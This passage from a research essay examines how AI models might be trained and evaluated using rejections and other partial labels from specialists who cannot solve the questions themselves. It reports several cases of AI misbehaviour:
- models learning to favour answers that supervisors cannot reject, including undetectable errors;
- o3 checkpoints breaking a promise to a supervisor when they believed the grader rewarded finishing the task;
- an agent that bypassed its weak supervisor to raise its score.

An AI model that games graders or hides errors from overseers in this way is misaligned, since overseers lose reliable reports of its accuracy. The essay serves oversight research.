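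The training method can make the problem worse. Under GRPO and similar methods, a group of answers that are all wrong produces no update, because none scores above or below the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability in which the reward was exactly zero for 156 steps. Wu and colleagues used a method of this type, and their batches often contained no right answers early in training on the puzzles.

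A model that knows more than its supervisors may well be able to learn from its errors, but getting someone to identify them is harder. In both Zhu's and Wu's experiments, a program penalised every wrong answer and no right ones, so any answer without a penalty was certainly right. A specialist's failure to reject an answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Which errors supervisors catch also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, because language models learn more from these than from other wrong solutions. It also cites an earlier finding that near misses are more useful for training than random wrong answers. But supervisors are probably least able to reject plausible errors.

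Two other papers extend the approach to tasks closer to ordinary use. *EAPO* (2026) applies it to open-ended questions and sorts answers into positive and negative by comparing their rewards with the mean. A below-average answer can still be acceptable, so unlike a complementary label, a "negative" here doesn't rule anything out. *PGPO* (2026) studies agents that carry out multi-step tasks. In one experiment, giving failed runs a reward of −10 instead of 0 was not enough for effective training. The paper concludes that distinguishing between failures helps only if the credit or blame assigned to each step is well calibrated. A supervisor who can say only that a run failed doesn't provide this step-level information.

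### Answers that nobody can reject

Suppose a hospital rewards a model whenever the relevant specialist does not reject its diagnosis. The lung specialist rejects 95% of false embolism diagnoses, the psychiatrist rejects 60% of false panic disorder diagnoses, and neither ever rejects a correct one. Among patients with a certain set of symptoms, 50% have an embolism and 30% have panic disorder.

If the model diagnoses an embolism in all these patients, it earns the reward for the 50% who have one and for 5% of the rest, or 52.5% in total. If it diagnoses panic disorder, it earns the reward for the 30% who have it and for 40% of the rest, or 58%. Training will therefore favour panic disorder, although that diagnosis is wrong more often. Trial and error is enough to produce this result, even if the model has no information about psychiatrists.

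If the hospital knows how often each specialist catches errors, it can weight the penalties to compensate, just as it can weight hits when it measures accuracy. But weighting can't correct for errors that a specialist never catches.

For example, suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time, an obvious error 30% of the time and an undetectable error 20% of the time. If training removes the obvious errors and increases the other two shares in proportion, the share of diagnoses that specialists accept rises from 70% to 100%. Accuracy rises only from 50% to 71%, and undetectable errors rise from 20% to 29%. The hospital would therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

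The harm is greater if specialists occasionally reject a right answer, because undetectable errors then receive a higher average reward than right answers. Developers often limit how far training can change a model by adding a penalty, of strength β, for departing from its original behaviour. The ideal result of training then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose specialists reject 3% of right diagnoses in the example, so that a right diagnosis receives an average reward of 0.97 and an undetectable error receives 1. At β = 0.1, undetectable errors end up as 35% of all diagnoses. With the same labels but β = 0.01, which lets training change the model much more, they reach 89%.

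When a model writes its own answers, it can also avoid rejection by not committing to one. If a wrong diagnosis loses a point and a right one earns nothing, "more tests are needed" is never worse than a diagnosis and usually better. Rewarding right answers should help. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, answering scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 75%. However, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained under such a rule can learn to do the opposite. The paper proposes making the model always answer and state its confidence during training, and letting it abstain only in use, when its stated confidence is low. This requires someone who can confirm right answers, which supervisors who give only rejections cannot do.

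A model might also learn to seek approval from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, regardless of what its developers intended. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because seeking approval and following the developers' intentions lead to the same answer whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

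They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences also rose on average during the run, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead set users against developers, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

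This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards, but it is less direct evidence about partial labels. The documents stated what the grader preferred, whereas a model trained on rejections would have to infer which errors its supervisors miss. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model of this kind will pursue what looks correct to a flawed grader over what is correct. They add that further training may not remove this behavior, because a model that predicts its grader well earns as much reward as one that does what the developers intended.

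### Written feedback

A specialist who rejects a diagnosis usually has a reason, but a yes/no form has no place to record it. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) calculate how much such details could help. In one example, a model has to find a solution with L steps and S possibilities for each step. They bound a measure of how hard this is to learn, which depends on the kind of feedback the model receives. The last column gives the bound for five steps with ten possibilities each, ignoring constant factors.

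| Feedback on each attempt | Bound on difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

A plain rejection belongs in the first row. Pointing to the first mistake reduces the bound by a factor of 2,000, and the supervisor doesn't need to know what the right step was. This is still a partial label, and many specialists could probably give it.

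Written feedback also did better in experiments, though under easier conditions than oversight would involve. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large language model critique a much smaller model's answers. In one of their methods, the small model revises its answer using the critique and then learns to produce the revised answer without it. This method reached 80% accuracy on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 37% for GRPO, which uses only a score. On MATH500 it was only slightly better, at 55% against 53%. When the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, the method did worse on both tasks.

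The critic in these experiments was far larger than the model it criticised, whereas human supervisors of an advanced model would know less than the model in many areas. Training also used a score for each answer, so the experiments don't show that critiques can replace a reliable score. In a survey of such methods, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. Correction would probably also get worse if the critics were specialists who found the model's mistakes plausible.

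Even so, it would be worth asking the cardiologist to write down which finding rules out myocarditis. Her reason may apply to many other patients, and another doctor can check it. It would also help a developer tell a careful rejection from a careless click.

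## Testing the method where supervisors cannot check the answer

A convincing test of partial labels needs human supervisors who cannot solve the questions, whereas Yin and colleagues simulated their specialists with a program. The model must be better at the task than its supervisors, and the researchers need a reliable answer key that the supervisors never see. The researchers should also compare partial labels with other uses of the supervisors' time, such as asking for their best guesses.

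Testing the method in this setting requires answers that supervisors cannot check, and reliable answers to compare them with. These requirements conflict, because if a reliable answer exists, somebody was able to find it. Researchers have worked around this by recruiting supervisors who know less than the available experts, or by having a weak model supervise a strong one.

### Non-experts supervising, experts scoring

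Bowman and colleagues took the first approach in 2022, using a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than experts. The non-experts can use any method to get reliable work out of the model, as long as the experts don't help. Once the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, the experts check whether they are right.

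The 2022 experiment simplified the method by using existing answer keys instead of experts and not training the model. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

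| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
| The same people, combined by a weighted vote | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but they were overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. This is a bad sign for partial labels, because a rejection is useful only if people are right when they feel sure.

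Two features of the experiment made it easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five participants on each task, because that person scored far higher alone than the others (on MMLU, 84% against an average of 57%) and beat the model. The design requires supervisors who know less than the model, but leaving out the best ones makes it harder to notice when the model's help adds nothing.

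Participants also used yes/no questions to expose inconsistencies in the assistant's answers. They asked it whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time. In the specialists' protocol, people answer such questions instead of the assistant, so this is little evidence of how well people would answer them.

MMLU has since become too easy for this purpose. Yin and colleagues found that even GPT-5-nano scored 78% on the harder MMLU-Pro. A sandwiching experiment today needs harder questions, or questions whose answers become known later by other means.

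### Weak models supervising strong ones

The second approach needs no people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model label a set of questions and trained a much larger model on its labels. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to show what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

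PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%.

In experiments with OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family, students nearly always beat their supervisors. A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half the performance gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost zero to over 40%, depending on how far apart the two models were in capability. It was only about 10% for predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. This last result is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train models in RLHF.

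The students partly learned to copy their supervisors' mistakes. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the supervisor's label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Because the term favors the student's answer over the supervisor's label, the method's safety depends on the student's existing tendencies.

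Burns and colleagues also gave reasons why overseeing a superhuman model could be harder than overseeing the student models in their experiments. A superhuman model will probably be good at predicting what people would say, so it may imitate human errors more easily. The student models had also been trained on much human writing about similar tasks, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out.

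By April 2026, AI agents were doing this research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) compares their work with that of human researchers on a dataset of chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, adds that when they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

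One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry. The same problem could affect tests of partial labels, because a student can score well without learning anything from its supervisor.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) can be high even when the student learns little from the weak labels. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the supervisor scored 43% on multiple-choice questions, the student scored 74% before any training, and the ceiling was 81%. The untrained student had therefore already "recovered" 81% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Training on randomly chosen weak labels added less than a point, which raised the PGR to 83%. *Trust Functions* instead measures progress from the untrained student's score,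 and by that measure the same training recovered 12% of the gap to the ceiling. A test of partial labels should report this second measure and also train a student on shuffled labels as a control.

### Would a partial label beat a best guess?

A supervisor who cannot solve a question can still guess, and a guess may convey more information than a rejection, which rules out one option. Suppose there are six equally likely options. Correctly rejecting a random wrong option conveys log₂(6/5), or 0.26 bits. A best guess that is right 36% of the time, with errors spread evenly, conveys only 0.16 bits. The two would convey equal information if the guess were right about 42% of the time, or if it stayed at 36% and about 2.4% of rejections were false. The Mechanical Turk workers who rejected image classes made more mistakes than that. Which label is more informative therefore depends on error rates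 that nobody has measured for specialists on questions they can't solve.

Weak-to-strong experiments could test this with few resources, but no published one seems to have used a supervisor that gives sets or rejections. The usual datasets don't allow it because their questions have only two possible answers, and rejecting one is the same as labeling the other correct. Burns and colleagues converted their 22 language tasks to this format, and the three datasets of Wen and colleagues also use it.

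A few studies let the supervisor abstain, which is the least informative partial label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) trains the student only on the questions that a weak labeller labelled and seeks to bound the student's error on all questions, including the unlabelled ones.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter has a similar effect in practice. They trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right, and kept only the labels with the highest scores. One weak supervisor scored 53% on multiple-choice tests, but 98% of its labels that the filter kept were right. In five of eight comparisons on such tests, students trained on the filtered labels did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct answers. They did significantly better in one and worse in two.

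This shows how much supervision could improve if supervisors stayed silent when they would be wrong. But the filter was trained on questions with known answers, and it became less reliable when the task format changed. It also uses the supervisor's internal activity, which a hospital can't get from a cardiologist. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead asked the weak models how confident they were and kept the most confident answers, students trained on those answers did slightly worse than students trained on randomly chosen labels in all four mathematics comparisons. Specialists may know their own limits better than these small models do, but a test should measure whether they do.

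In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer. For those questions, they drop the weak labels and train the strong model on its own answers. This beat the methods they compared it with on three benchmarks. The drawback for oversight is that the strong model's answers to those questions are not checked against the weak labels.

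The best evidence for sets comes from the opposite arrangement, where a large model labels the training data for a small one. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to list every label that might fit a text instead of choosing one. On three datasets, its lists contained the right label 14 to 27 percentage points more often than its single choices were correct. A small model trained on the lists beat one trained on single choices in all six tasks, by about 7 points in one and less than 4 in the others. The training method resembled PRODEN, but it also filtered out doubtful examples and sharpened the reliable ones, so the lists may not account for all of the improvement.

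The missing experiment would be easy to run. A weak model would answer the same ten-option questions by giving its best guess, by listing candidates, and by saying yes or no to a random option. A strong model would then train on each kind of label separately. Wen and colleagues needed less than two hours for each training run with their models. The experiment would show whether a strong model learns more from a weak supervisor's rejections than from its guesses, though it couldn't show how doctors behave.

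### Who writes the list of options

Partial labels require a list of options that contains exactly one right answer. Benchmarks come with such a list, but in real oversight someone has to write it before anybody knows the answer.

Yin and colleagues use debugging as an example. Suppose an online shop has separate teams for its website, payments, stock database and deliveries, and it sometimes charges a customer twice. If the fault is in the payments code, the other three teams can truthfully say that it isn't theirs.

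But suppose the website resends a request if it gets no reply within ten seconds, and the payments system treats every request as a new purchase. Each part works as its own team intended, and the fault is in how they interact. All four teams check their code, find nothing wrong and say "not ours". An investigator who rules out teams one by one would stop after three rejections and blame whichever team was left.

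Faults that lie between parts also distort the accuracy estimate. A model that has to name one of the four parts is always wrong about them, but the formula gives it 25% accuracy on them instead of zero, because a random rejection falls on its answer one time in four instead of one in three. Suppose a fifth of all faults lie between parts and the model is right about 80% of the others, so its true accuracy is 64%. The estimate from the noes is 66%, which is close. The estimate from the yeses is 80%, because they come only from faults inside a part. The usual weighted average of the two is about 74%. The share of yeses would drop from 25% to 20%, which is a sign of the problem, but teams that overlook their own faults would cause the same drop.

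The shop could add an option for each pair of parts. Four parts make only six pairs, but ten make 45, which brings the list to 55 options. At 80% accuracy, replacing one ordinary label would then take about 67 rejections, compared with 11 for the ten parts alone. Someone who understands both parts would have to judge each pair. There may also be no single right answer, because the shop could fix the double charge in either part.

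In medicine, too, a fault can lie in how components interact. A patient may take one drug from her cardiologist and another from her psychiatrist that are each safe alone but together disturb her heart rhythm. Adding "something else" as an option would make the list of diagnoses complete, but no specialist could rule it out without judging the whole case. An AI system could write the list, but it would tend to leave out diagnoses it had missed when producing its own answer, and that answer is most likely to be wrong when the correct diagnosis is among them.

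Yin and colleagues concede that complementary labels may be ill-defined for some open-ended problems. Researchers testing the method should therefore count and report the cases whose possible answers can't be listed, because results that exclude those cases apply only to the rest.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide whom to ask

Supervisors use their time better if they check only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI system. Human raters and an AI rater separately judged whether each sentence was accurate, and more careful human raters supplied the answer key.

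Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of raters 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human vote reached 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be a little smaller.)

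Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources. When they saw its reasoning and verdict as well, they tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong. In a later round, after the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Specialists who give partial labels should therefore not see the model's answer.

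Relying on the AI's confidence also has a limit. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and more than half of them (about 125) were in sentences it was confident about, where no human vote could correct them.

A hospital could combine the two methods by sending specialists mostly the cases on which the AI is unsure. It would still have to draw the option at random within each case. To estimate the AI's overall accuracy, it would also have to send a random sample of the confident cases and give each of them more weight. Otherwise it would learn nothing about the AI's confident mistakes, which are the most worrying kind.

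### Modelling what supervisors believe

Developers can also get more from fallible supervisors by working out what the supervisors thought they were judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* starts from a well-known failure in which an AI system was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew about this mistake could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, and reward real grasps from then on.

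The paper describes behaviour by a set of features, such as "the hand holds the ball". It models a person's rating as a sum over these features, multiplying how strongly she believes each one is present by how much she values it. A developer who knows her beliefs can solve for her values, provided her beliefs vary enough between examples. If she thinks the hand moves smoothly in exactly the clips where she thinks it holds the ball, the developer can't tell from her ratings which of the two she values.

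In diagnosis, the hospital already knows that the doctors value the right answer, but it also needs to know how their beliefs depend on the patient's real disease. If it knew that the psychiatrist mistakes every small embolism for panic disorder, it would know not to count his acceptance of that diagnosis as evidence. But this is the same kind of knowledge as the transition matrix, and just as hard to get. The paper relaxes the requirement by showing that a belief model need not be exact if it can represent everything the true one can. It suggests building such models from large AI models, but the proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and an AI model may miss the same things the doctors miss.

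### A study on hard diagnoses

Medicine is now a suitable setting for this test. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians diagnosed very hard published cases. Both worked through each case by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right in 83% of cases, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right in 36%. A study of partial labels would need complete case files and lists of options. These would change the difficulty, so the researchers would have to measure both accuracies again.

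Researchers could collect 300 unpublished cases from hospitals, so that the cases are not in any model's training data. Each case needs a diagnosis confirmed by later evidence, such as a biopsy, a genetic test or an autopsy. A separate team would keep these diagnoses hidden until the end of the study. Two physicians who don't know the diagnosis would write six possible diagnoses for each case, each from a different specialty. If the true diagnosis is not on the list, the case stays in the study and any answer from the model counts as wrong.

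Sixty specialists would each read 30 cases, with six specialists reading each case. At ten minutes per reading, the 1,800 readings would take 300 hours. Each specialist would first answer a question about the disease in her own field, such as "Is it myocarditis?", with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". She would then give her best guess from the whole list of diseases. The specialists would not see the model's answer or learn the correct one.

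Asking all six specialists about every case takes more work than the one-question protocol, but it removes the random variation that comes from asking only one. If all six answer perfectly, the accuracy formula gives exactly the model's true accuracy on these cases, so any gap between the formula's result and the true accuracy must come from the specialists' mistakes or from the lists. If the verdict on the model's answer is wrong in one case in eight, the gap would have a standard error of about two points. The researchers could also draw one answer per case at random, thousands of times, to see how the one-question protocol would have performed.

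The most important result would be what specialists say about their own disease when they fail to recognise it. Suppose this happens in 90 of the 300 cases, the model is right in 70% of them, and the other five specialists always rule out their own diseases correctly. The table shows the accuracy that would be estimated from the specialists' "no" answers in these 90 cases.

| How often the responsible specialist says "no" instead of "can't tell" | Estimated accuracy |
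|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| 10% of the time | 64% |
| Half the time | 41% |
| Always | 17% |

In the last row, every option gets a rejection in every case, so the estimate is one in six however accurate the model is. Partial labels can therefore measure accuracy beyond the experts' knowledge only if experts recognise when they cannot judge an answer. Experts who are too cautious make the estimate too high. If specialists marked half of the model's wrong answers "can't tell" but rejected every other wrong option, the estimate for the same cases would be 85%.

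Two of the comparisons use the same readings. The first uses the specialists' best guesses, which show what they could have contributed without partial labels and whether the cases were really too hard for them. The second uses the direct judgment of the model's answer by the specialist responsible for it, which is a cheaper way to measure a single model. For a third comparison, three generalists per case could each spend 20 minutes working with an AI assistant, as in a sandwiching experiment. This would take another 300 hours, though generalists' hours may well cost less than specialists'.

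The researchers should also consider using the time to confirm diagnoses instead. With 83% accuracy and one random question per case, 300 specialist answers take 50 hours and measure accuracy about as precisely as 93 confirmed diagnoses. Partial labels therefore save time only if confirming a diagnosis takes more than about 32 minutes of a doctor's work.

The researchers could also tell a second copy of the model to choose the answer that specialists are least likely to rule out, instead of the one most likely to be right. This would imitate what training on rejections might produce. The comparison would take no extra specialist time, because the existing labels can score both copies.

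The researchers should decide beforehand what would count against the method. An error of more than five percentage points in the model's estimated accuracy over all 300 cases would count against it, as would an error of more than ten points on the cases that the responsible specialist failed to recognise. Partial labels would also not be worth collecting if using the specialists' most common best guess as the answer key gave an equally good estimate. If the second copy of the model scored higher on the partial labels than the first but was right less often, nobody should train a medical model on such labels, even if the accuracy estimates were good.

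Before hiring 60 specialists, the researchers could run a 30-hour pilot with six specialists and 30 cases. If specialists in the pilot often firmly rule out diseases in their own field that later prove to be the correct diagnosis, the full study would probably not be worth running.
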